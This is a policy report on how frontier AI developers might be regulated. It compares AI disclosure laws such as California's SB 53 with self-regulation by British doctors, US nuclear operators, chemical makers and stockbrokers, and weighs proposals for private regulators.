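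This removes the evidence that the cards made people healthier, though it doesn't prove they had no benefit. Customers may still have cared about the grades, and some kitchens may have become cleaner. But higher scores are weak evidence of cleaner kitchens if inspectors become more generous once a grade affects a restaurant's income. In an earlier article, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and found serious grade inflation in San Diego. In New York, grading drew inspectors away from more hazardous restaurants and towards settling disputes over grades.

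Disclosure faces more obstacles for AI than for restaurants. AI developers mostly grade themselves, their reports are long and technical, and the people a cyberattack would harm can't avoid it by choosing a different model, the way diners can avoid a restaurant.

### How much AI developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 developers on 100 items of information about their models and practices. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened once people used their models.

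The fall is partly due to the researchers changing the questions and adding companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The index measures whether developers disclose information, not whether that information is true or their models are safe. It came out in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it is more useful as a baseline than as evidence of the law's effects.

Evidence from SB 53's first year is thin. California's first annual summaries of incident reports and whistleblower reports are due on 1 January 2027. In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply. Without a published framework, outsiders would have had little to compare the release with. But OpenAI had written the wording it called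 ambiguous, and it had an incentive to prefer the lenient reading.

SB 53 follows the principle of "trust but verify" that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had recommended to the governor. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published advice on putting it into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls SB 53 a critical first step because it produces evidence for later laws. It recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears about enough serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state has only a small pool of experts for this work. Since working on the report, one member of the team has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI.

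Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law relies on trusting developers without requiring verification. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute largely supports this reading. It requires officials to review incident reports but gives them no specific power to test a model or inspect a developer's records.

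### Whether anyone can check or use the information

Guha and colleagues conclude from research on other industries that disclosure works best when people can understand it, act on it and verify it. They use food labels to illustrate verification. American regulators had stopped randomly sampling foods, and a 1994 government audit concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

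Penalties do not ensure disclosure if officials never impose them. Sponsors of American clinical trials must record their results in a federal database or risk fines of thousands of dollars a day. According to a study that Guha and colleagues cite, almost 55% of a sample of trials broke the reporting rules, yet officials punished no one. Government agencies can also fail to disclose fully. When federal agencies had to list their uses of AI, at most half of those known to use it published a list, and the border agency left out its face-scanning system because it did not classify the system as AI.

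Company accounts are the main counterexample. Few small investors read them, but analysts do, and share prices reflect much of what they learn. Shareholders can sue over false statements, or sell if they dislike the accounts. AI disclosure has some equivalents. Journalists and rival laboratories can read safety reports on everyone else's behalf, and SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. However, only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties for breaking SB 53's disclosure rules, and Illinois does not let private citizens sue under its law.

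Suppose a developer with revenue of $20 billion finds a dangerous capability just before launch, and disclosing it would mean a delay costing $150 million. In California, a $1 million penalty for hiding the result would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. A European fine of $600 million would make disclosure cheaper than concealment if the chance of being caught were above 25%. A scandal, or penalties for several violations, would add to the cost of concealment in both places, but the size of the fine still affects how much checking a regulator must do to deter it.

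Studies of financial disclosure differ on how much disclosure rules depend on enforcement. One found that new accounting rules brought benefits mainly in countries that also strengthened enforcement at the time. Another found that disclosure rules led hedge funds to improve their internal governance even without much enforcement, but hedge funds have sophisticated investors. By analogy, a bank that buys AI services and has its own security team might put useful pressure on a developer, but a school probably could not.

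Buyers also need information relevant to their own decisions. Guha and colleagues recommend disclosing how well a system performs instead of how its developer built it. Their example is a Meta model that invented false science even though it was trained on carefully selected scientific papers. The state laws require test results, but only for catastrophic risks. A school choosing a chatbot can therefore learn whether the model might help someone build a weapon, but not how often it gives pupils wrong answers.

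Disclosure can even do harm. In several experiments that Guha and colleagues cite, advisers who revealed a conflict of interest felt freer to give biased advice, and clients found it harder to refuse the advice because refusing looked like distrust. A developer might similarly feel entitled to proceed once it had published a risk. Detailed paperwork for every new version could also delay fixes to a faulty model.

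Disclosure has a political advantage. Guha and colleagues point out that legislators can agree to require disclosure of a practice without agreeing on whether to ban it, which may help explain the 110–0 vote in Illinois.

The objection that nobody can verify the information is strongest against the laws in California and New York. It should weaken in Illinois once audits begin in 2028, although the developer will choose and pay the auditor. The objection that nobody can act on the information applies to all three states. A developer could accurately report that its model might help someone kill thousands of people, follow a framework that permits the release, and launch the model the same day without breaking any of the three laws. In the EU, the Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model, if the AI Office had enough staff to read the report and test the claim.

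## Self-regulation by doctors, nuclear operators and chemical makers

Under the American state laws, each developer writes its own safety framework. Rival developers know enough about frontier models to judge whether a framework is strict enough, but few outsiders do. Doctors, nuclear operators and chemical makers have all set up bodies in which peers judge one another, with results ranging from real improvement to possible harm.

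### What a profession offers

A firm joins a trade association by paying a fee and accepting its rules, and it can go on selling the same products if the association expels it. Trade associations exist to serve their members. For example, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the Chemical Manufacturers Association's original purpose was to protect member firms from government regulation that would hurt them.

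A profession such as medicine regulates individuals. Doctors must pass examinations before they practise, and they owe patients duties that an employer cannot waive. A surgeon therefore has grounds to refuse if a manager wants her to operate without enough nurses. If she breaks those duties badly enough, the profession can stop her working as a doctor by removing her from its register, whereas a chemical company that leaves its trade association can still make chemicals.

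### The General Medical Council

Britain's General Medical Council (GMC) has kept the register of doctors since 1858, when Parliament wanted the public to be able to tell qualified practitioners from unqualified ones. Doctors long held a large majority on the council. As late as 2002, only 25 of its 104 members were lay people. Two scandals in the 1990s were a major reason that majority ended.

Babies who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary died unusually often. An anaesthetist, Stephen Bolsin, began raising concerns in 1990, but the operations continued until 1995. A public inquiry later estimated that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one died there than would have died at a typical unit. The General Medical Council struck off a surgeon and the hospital's chief executive, also a doctor, in 1998. Colleagues had known about the problem years earlier, but the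 council had no routine way to learn what they knew. Until 1997 it also had no power over a doctor who was incompetent but neither ill nor guilty of misconduct.

A public inquiry found that Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, had murdered about 215 patients. In 1976 a court had convicted him of forging prescriptions for a drug he was addicted to, and the General Medical Council (GMC) had sent him only a warning letter. Nobody could have predicted murder from that offence, and the police and the system for certifying deaths also failed to detect his crimes. But the inquiry's 2004 report on medical regulation concluded that the GMC had too often put doctors' interests first. One reason was that doctors elected most of the council and expected it to represent them.

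Since 2009 doctors have not elected any members of the General Medical Council (GMC), and half of its members have been lay people. The GMC also stopped requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt in disciplinary cases and now requires only that an allegation be more likely true than not. Since 2012 doctors have had to show every five years that they are still fit to practise, and a separate tribunal has heard serious cases. Another public body can appeal to a court if it thinks a ruling is too lenient. The GMC is now closer to a public regulator that employs medical expertise than to a profession governing itself. It is hard to measure how much safer these changes made patients, because they came within a few years of one another and no group of British doctors stayed under the old rules.

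Under the GMC's old arrangements, the penalty was severe but doctors were unlikely to face it. If losing a career costs a doctor £1 million and the chance of being struck off for careless work is one in 10,000, carelessness costs the doctor £100 on average. Raising that chance deters carelessness more than making the penalty harsher, and it requires people who look for problems without waiting for a complaint.

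### Whether licences improve quality

The clearest evidence that licensing can save lives comes from childbirth. American states and cities began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, so researchers can compare places that had just introduced licensing with places that had not. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by 7–8% and may have slightly reduced deaths among infants. At roughly the American rate in 1930, 700 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, that means about 50 fewer deaths per 100,000 births. However, governments imposed these licences, so the result supports checking competence at entry more than letting a profession run the checks.

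Most licensed work is less dangerous than delivering babies. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2023) studied occupations that some states license and others do not. Licensing raised wages but reduced employment. On average, it reduced the total benefit that workers and consumers get from an occupation by 12%. Consumers valued the licensed work more, but only by about 80% of the increase in price. Workers bore most of the loss, because higher wages did not make up for the training that the licence required. Practitioners usually dominate American licensing boards, so the result fits Leland's prediction that a profession will set its standard too high.

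The two studies are compatible. Kleiner and Soltas's estimate relies on differences in licensing between states, which arise mostly in occupations where the danger is modest. Every state licenses doctors, so the estimate is of little use for judging medical licensing. Licensing is more likely to be worthwhile when a mistake can kill and the customer cannot judge the work. That favours licensing for frontier AI, though neither study measured harm to people other than the customer.

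### AI engineers as a possible profession

AI engineering has almost none of the features of a profession. Engineers do not have to pass an examination before training a frontier model, and no register lists those who do this work. An engineer dismissed from one laboratory for recklessness can start at another the following week. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society for computer scientists, has a code of ethics that puts the public good first, but joining is optional and the society's heaviest penalty is expulsion. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers but does not require them to report.

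Medical licensing would be hard to copy directly, because one surgeon leads an operation, while hundreds of people build a model and executives decide when to release it. Civil engineering is a closer precedent. A licensed engineer often has to sign the design of a bridge and can lose the licence for negligence. A law could similarly require a licensed person to sign a model's risk report. That person would have a reason to refuse to sign a bad report, since losing the licence would also stop them from signing reports for any later employer. But an examining body would have to know what a competent risk assessment looks like, and specialists still disagree about how to assess dangers such as loss of control.

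### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Three decades later the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling.

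INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members, of whom a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week or two on writing and review. On site, they watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined how the plant learned from its mistakes. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want managers to aim only at ticking boxes.

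INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1 and another 40–50% got a 2. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 companies and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. At the conference dinner for all guests, INPO named only the sites with a 1.

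The executives cared about one another's grades because an accident at one company's reactor could turn the public against all of them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews, takes its title from this shared risk. A well-run company might therefore lend engineers to a badly run one. Officials told Rees that before Three Mile Island, each company had operated in isolation.

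Insurance also gave plant owners a financial reason to meet INPO's standards. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the owners run jointly, covered damage on their own sites. The insurer could see INPO's grades and charged lower premiums for better ones. A company that left INPO had to show the insurer how it would replace INPO's oversight, and in practice risked losing its cover. Owners also save money directly when a plant runs well. An INPO executive interviewed for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

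INPO could afford inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected. It had about 400 employees and matched the industry's salaries. The companies paid according to how many reactors they owned, and its 2010 budget was $99 million, or nearly $1 million per reactor. The total was about ten times the annual budget that the Associated Press reported for the US government's AI testing centre in 2026.

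The Deepwater Horizon commission reported that nuclear safety had improved since the 1980s, with far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents. It is less clear how much INPO contributed, because every company joined, leaving no nonmembers for comparison, and federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that some inspections were too lenient and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

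### Peach Bottom and the regulator behind INPO

Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, was a test of peer pressure on a company that resisted it. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the plant, according to a chronology by the campaign group TMIA. INPO followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters, but the plant kept running for more than two years.

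On 24 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, heard that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the plant's one working reactor to shut down within 36 hours (NRC, *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty*, 1987). The Deepwater Horizon commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting this order. But the NRC's account from the time and an internal paper by its executive director (Stello, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, 1988) mention only the new reports about sleeping operators.

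INPO's influence is easier to see after the shutdown. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, submitted a recovery plan, a panel convened by INPO called it seriously flawed. INPO criticised management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. The NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million and 33 operators $500 to $1,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The NRC did not lift the shutdown order until April 1989.

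INPO noticed the decline early but could not close the plant, whereas the NRC closed it within a week of hearing about the sleeping operators. It took both to change the management, because the executives could not hold out against the industry's criticism while the NRC kept their reactors idle. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase King and Lenox quote to explain why nuclear self-regulation worked.

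A private inspector can also make a public regulator less informative. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (GAO, 1991), a report by Congress's auditors, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports but could not keep them or base regulatory action on them. This separation probably made plant staff more candid with INPO. But about a dozen times in two years, the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's warnings were confidential, so the public might not have learned about those problems.

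The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes changes, some still proposals, that reduce its routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has justified reducing inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

Yet INPO is voluntary, and some new companies are reluctant to join. Of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors, only one belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers in April 2026. An adviser to one start-up said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not decided how to oversee small commercial reactors. Most of these companies were years from producing electricity, and INPO was negotiating with others, so more may still join. If they don't, the NRC will have cut its inspections because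 of a system that doesn't cover the least experienced operators.

### Responsible Care and its missing inspectors

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the American trade association adopted it in 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful firms suffered for other firms' accidents, as nuclear operators did.

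Members had to accept ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices but not results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes" but gave no amount, so a firm could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each firm graded its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody from outside checked it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any firm for ignoring the codes.

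The Deepwater Horizon commission cited analysis that attributed the programme's success to executives who pressed lagging firms at industry meetings. King and Lenox tested whether the programme had succeeded at all. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit.

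Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which compared each firm with itself over time, found no significant difference. It relied entirely on firms that joined or left during the study, and there were few of these because membership grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox therefore warned against concluding that the programme had made pollution worse, but they were more confident that it had not made members improve faster. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half in the same period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the programme had not caused.

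Firms choose whether to join, so any comparison of members and non-members is doubtful. A firm might join because it finds pollution hard to reduce and wants advice. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this partly by looking at each firm's other plants. Suppose local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey makes Dow more likely to join. That pressure should not directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana, so if pollution there changes too, membership is a plausible cause. The method fails if Dow copies its New Jersey improvements in Louisiana, although the researchers ran statistical tests for this kind of problem.

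Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase would cancel more than three years' progress. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and found smaller increases in pollution per employee, and only in some of its calculations. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but none of these studies found that members on average cleaned up faster than comparable firms.

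One explanation for an increase is that neighbours and officials may have watched a firm less closely because it belonged to Responsible Care, so the firm could spend less on pollution control.

The same two researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership of the programme prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which still implied savings of $180 million a year. The two estimates are too far apart to show how well the programme worked, but both suggest that it reduced accidents.

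Members may have done better on accidents because an explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the damage from routine emissions falls on other people. AI developers likewise have a stronger self-interest in preventing the theft of a model than its misuse against strangers.

### The move to outside certification

The chemical makers' association first tried peer review, in 1996, but the reviewers did not audit compliance. In 1992, an outside group had tested the members' promise to be open by telephoning 192 plants with nine questions about their policies. Only about 19 plants answered all nine. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of plants could or would share the information the programme required, according to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

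From 2005 members had to hire independent certifiers and renew their certificates every three years. Li and her co-authors compared 1,460 plants before and after the change and found no significant effect on accidents. They suggest that firms already had enough reason to prevent accidents. They also found that the programme no longer reduced accidents significantly between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because firms outside it had caught up.

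Certification may have worked better against pollution. Li and colleagues cite another study in which members cut pollution by more than non-members after certification began. If that result holds, outside checks helped most where firms had the least reason of their own to improve. But certifiers check a firm's management practices, and a firm with well-documented procedures can still pollute heavily.

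### Conditions for credible self-regulation

The three cases suggest five conditions that help a body to control its own members.

| Condition | UK doctors before the reforms | US nuclear operators | US chemical makers before 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | No | 26 companies | 130 to 160 firms |
| Shared reputation | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Regular inspection | No, mostly complaints | Every two years | No |
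| Real sanctions | Removal from the register | Insurance costs and pressure on executives | Expulsion, not used by 2000 |
| Public backstop | Distant | The NRC can close a plant | Agencies enforced the law but not the codes |
| Result | Slow to act on known problems | Safer, but the cause is uncertain | No cleaner than others; probably fewer accidents at first |

A shared reputation gives firms a reason to set up a self-regulatory body, but Responsible Care shows that it is not enough to make the body work. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' image without fixing the underlying problem. A chemical company benefits from public trust even if the river is as dirty as before, whereas fishermen who agree to catch less will see whether the fish come back.

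Inspection and sanctions seem to depend on each other. The old GMC could end a doctor's career but rarely went looking for bad doctors. Firms could ignore the findings of an inspector who had no power to punish them. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists the ways firms can exploit a weak scheme. Bad firms join to look good, members stop making an effort after joining, and outsiders benefit from the better reputation without contributing to it.

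Two failures outside the three industries give some support to the case for a public backstop. The Deepwater Horizon commission describes a voluntary scheme, begun in 2004, in which American investment banks assessed their own risks. The regulator's chairman ended it during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed". In the same year a dam holding back coal ash collapsed in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons. Federal regulators had stepped back from controlling such waste and left it to a voluntary plan by the electricity industry. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also ran nuclear plants under INPO and the NRC. Working under a successful self-regulator at its nuclear plants did not make the company careful with coal ash, which no comparable inspector or regulator oversaw.

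Even so, three cases cannot show which of the five conditions are necessary. INPO met all five and early Responsible Care lacked several, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one. The number of members is the least certain condition, because no case involves a large group with good inspectors and a strong regulator, or a small group with neither. Responsible Care's change to outside certification comes closest to an experiment, since it altered one condition while most of the others stayed the same, but its results were mixed. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King reaches a similar list from a wider set of programmes. He emphasises outside pressure and impartial checks, and adds that members need a forum for revising the rules.

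The nuclear industry also had advantages that do not appear in the table. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, note that government regulation limited competition between electricity companies, so one company could help another run its reactor better without losing customers to it. The Deepwater Horizon commission doubted that oil companies could copy INPO exactly, because they used more varied and faster-changing technology than nuclear operators and worried about revealing trade secrets to one another and breaking antitrust law. The commission also insisted that a safety body stay separate from the industry's lobbying group.

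Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few and share a reputation, but they compete with one another as oil companies do. An engineer lent by one laboratory to inspect another would see the methods her employer would most like to copy. Permanent inspectors could avoid this problem if their contracts barred them from joining a rival soon after they left. Antitrust law would be a harder problem, because a court might treat an agreement between rivals to delay a model as a conspiracy to restrict supply. An AI equivalent of INPO, whether the developers' Frontier Model Forum or a new body, might therefore need a statute that allowed such agreements and a public agency that could enforce them.

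## Private rule-makers and auditors under government supervision

American stockbrokers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for them and can bar them from the industry. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. By contrast, no law required companies to join the nuclear operators' institute, which could not close a plant. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes that Congress copy the FINRA arrangement for AI developers. Other proposals would have the government license private companies to check developers, and California passed two laws about such companies in September 2026.

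### How stockbrokers regulate one another

The SEC has supervised self-regulating bodies, such as stock exchanges, since 1934. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. A company can choose which exchange to list its shares on, but a brokerage that wants to trade for customers must join FINRA.

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. The industry provides the money, an average of roughly $430,000 per firm, so FINRA does not depend on Congress for funds.

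FINRA writes the rules, but the SEC can reject or reverse them. To change its rule on how firms supervise their staff, for example, FINRA must invite public comments and get the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC also requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.

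FINRA's staff monitor and examine firms and investigate suspected violations. They can act without a complaint, whereas Britain's old General Medical Council mostly had to wait for one. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

FINRA mostly decides who may sell securities and how sellers must behave. It does not approve each share a broker sells, so an AI body that approved individual models would be doing a job that FINRA mostly does not do.

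### Price-fixing and Madoff

Prices on the Nasdaq stock market moved in eighths of a dollar, but in 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers hardly ever used the odd eighths, such as $20⅛, for many large companies. The gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices was therefore at least 25 cents. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again lost at least $250 to the gap, when a gap of one eighth would have cost $125. The SEC concluded in 1996 that FINRA's predecessor, which both owned Nasdaq and policed its dealers, had not enforced its rules properly. According to Thomas, the scandal led the SEC to require more varied boards, with seats reserved for the public.

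Bernard Madoff's fraud collapsed in December 2008. He had claimed to invest his clients' money but paid earlier clients with what later ones gave him. FINRA and its predecessor had examined his brokerage for years, but the fraud ran through his investment advice business, which FINRA said it had no authority to examine. The SEC did have that authority and had received several detailed warnings. FINRA later set up an office for whistleblowers.

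Thomas treats these failures as lessons for a new body. He reports that the SEC has repeatedly compared self-regulation with the alternatives and found that the expertise, flexibility and low cost of self-regulation outweigh the risk of capture, although the SEC was judging a system it runs. He also lists unresolved complaints. For example, FINRA can keep and spend the fines it collects, which gives it a reason to impose them. A new statute could forbid keeping fines from the start.

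### A FINRA for AI

Thomas, a Harvard law student, proposes building on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helps its members coordinate their work on risk. He notes that every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to it. Congress would create a new agency with a role like the SEC's and require developers above certain thresholds for computing power, revenue and research spending to join the Forum. The agency would then recognise the Forum as the industry's rule-maker.

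Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside agency-approved independent directors. The developers would lend researchers to the committees that write the audit rules, so the committees would have the developers' knowledge. Member fees would pay staff market salaries. The rules would cover only catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, and might set a minimum testing period before release or a minimum share of revenue for safety work. Small changes, such as a new version of a test, could take effect immediately, as they can at FINRA.

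In Thomas's example, a model scores above a threshold on the Forum's test for biological risk. Its developer must then run specified further tests and submit the results before release. If the results are inadequate, the developer must improve the safeguards, or the Forum can block the model. If the developer releases it anyway, the Forum can suspend the model and impose a fine, and the agency can go to court if the Forum does nothing. For models above the threshold, this is prior approval by a self-regulatory body.

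The main advantage is that the rules would bind every large developer, so none would lose customers to a rival by testing for longer. The statute could also exempt the Forum's safety rules from antitrust law.

American courts limit how much power Congress can give to a private body, so Thomas would let the agency overrule the Forum on both rules and penalties. The agency may also have to review some penalties before they take effect. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that tried to shut out a developer immediately might face the same objection, so the agency would need to be able to review an emergency order within hours.

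### A dozen members instead of 3,000

Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, each with great political and cultural influence. He acknowledges that this concentrates power, and he wants strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. He also sees an advantage in having few members, because a few companies are easier to watch than thousands of brokers, among whom he suggests a fraudster like Madoff can hide.

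But Madoff had been chairman of Nasdaq, and his reputation probably made officials less suspicious. His case is more a warning about powerful members than a reason to prefer a small number of them. The price-fixing scandal also suggests that a small group can harm customers. In 1996, 24 large dealers settled an antitrust case that the Justice Department had brought over the missing eighths in their price quotes, a practice that had cost customers money. Since it took an outside authority using antitrust law to act against the dealers, any antitrust exemption for AI developers would have to be narrow, covering safety rules but not prices or the timing of ordinary products.

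The body Thomas proposes would give each member a seat on its board, which FINRA could not do for its own members. With 12 developers on the board, independent directors would need at least 13 seats for a majority. Thomas calls for a balance between the two groups but gives no numbers.

Penalties are harder to use against a large member. If FINRA bars a small brokerage, its customers can move their accounts to another. If an AI body barred one of 12 developers, thousands of businesses might lose a service their products depend on, so both the body and the agency would hesitate to bar it. Suspending a single model would be a more credible threat, particularly if the developer could offer its previous model in the meantime.

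A small group could also write rules that suit most of its members at the expense of one or two. If ten of the 12 members sold only hosted services, for example, they could vote for tests that no model with downloadable weights could pass. Such a rule may be justified on safety grounds, and the agency would have to work out whether safety or competition was the real reason. Thomas thinks developers are unlikely to use compliance costs to keep out newcomers, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to comply. This is reasonable, but it applies only to exclusion through cost.

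To do that, the agency would need its own experts, so Thomas's proposal would need a well-funded supervisor as much as a well-funded Forum. The SEC's budget is slightly larger than FINRA's, whereas the US government's AI testing centre had less than a hundredth of FINRA's budget in late 2026. Without its own experts, the agency could not make a believable threat to step in, which DeMarzo and colleagues' result depends on.

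### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that several private regulators compete. In their *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the government decides what results developers must achieve and licenses private companies to ensure that developers achieve them. Every developer must hire one of these regulators but may choose which. The government might, for example, require that a model refuse 99.9% of requests for help with a biological weapon. One regulator might check this with human testers and another with automated attacks, and each would try to be cheaper or less disruptive than its rivals. A regulator whose clients missed the target could lose its licence.

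Competition among private regulators could produce better tests or more lenient ones, because a developer in a hurry will prefer the regulator that finds the fewest problems. The government therefore has to be able to tell a good regulator from a lax one. Thomas objects that the government would then have to develop and run its own tests, duplicating the private regulators' work. He would rather have a single body do the audits, or have auditors check whether a developer followed the required steps, which is easier to verify than a result.

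*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game model to study how the government should pay private regulators so that they stay vigilant. It warns against paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Suppose, to simplify, that good testing costs a regulator $1 million, and that the government pays it $5 million for each unsafe model it catches. Developers learn which regulators test well, and those regulators' clients avoid unsafe behaviour. A good regulator then catches nobody and loses $1 million, while a lax one also catches nobody but spends nothing.

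The paper recommends that the government always reward regulators, except when it finds that they missed something they should have caught. Suppose the reward is $3 million, and a good regulator keeps $2 million after paying for its tests. A lax regulator's clients cut corners. If the government discovers half of these cases, the lax regulator gets $1.5 million on average, so good testing is more profitable. If the government discovers only a fifth, the lax regulator averages $2.4 million and does better. In this example, the government must discover more than a third of the cases to make good testing more profitable.

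This partly answers Thomas, because the government has to repeat only enough of the tests, not all of them, though it still needs some testers. The model also depends on the government being able to discover missed dangers later, which may not be possible for a risk that nobody yet knows how to measure.

Ball's proposal for private governance differs by making membership optional. A developer that joined a government-certified private body would get protection from some lawsuits. If one member's safety lapse led the government to decertify the body, every member would lose that protection, so members would have a reason to watch one another. Thomas points out that this pressure is weak in a body with few members, and Ball would allow small bodies for specialised uses of AI. Thomas suggests requiring a minimum number of members, which would bring Ball's scheme close to Thomas's own.

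### California's two laws

California's SB 813 started out much closer to these proposals. An early version could have protected developers from liability in lawsuits over certified models, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. By July 2026, the bill would instead have created a seven-member commission to publish two levels of safety standard, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The state's Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI.

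The law Governor Newsom signed on 9 September contains neither the liability protection nor the commission. Under the final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), California's Government Operations Agency designates auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish the criteria and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

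A developer does not have to hire one of these organizations, or have any audit, before releasing a model. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the law a voluntary framework. If someone sues over harm from a model, its developer could use an audit as evidence. The fact that the audit met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a jury could consider the audit and still find against the developer.

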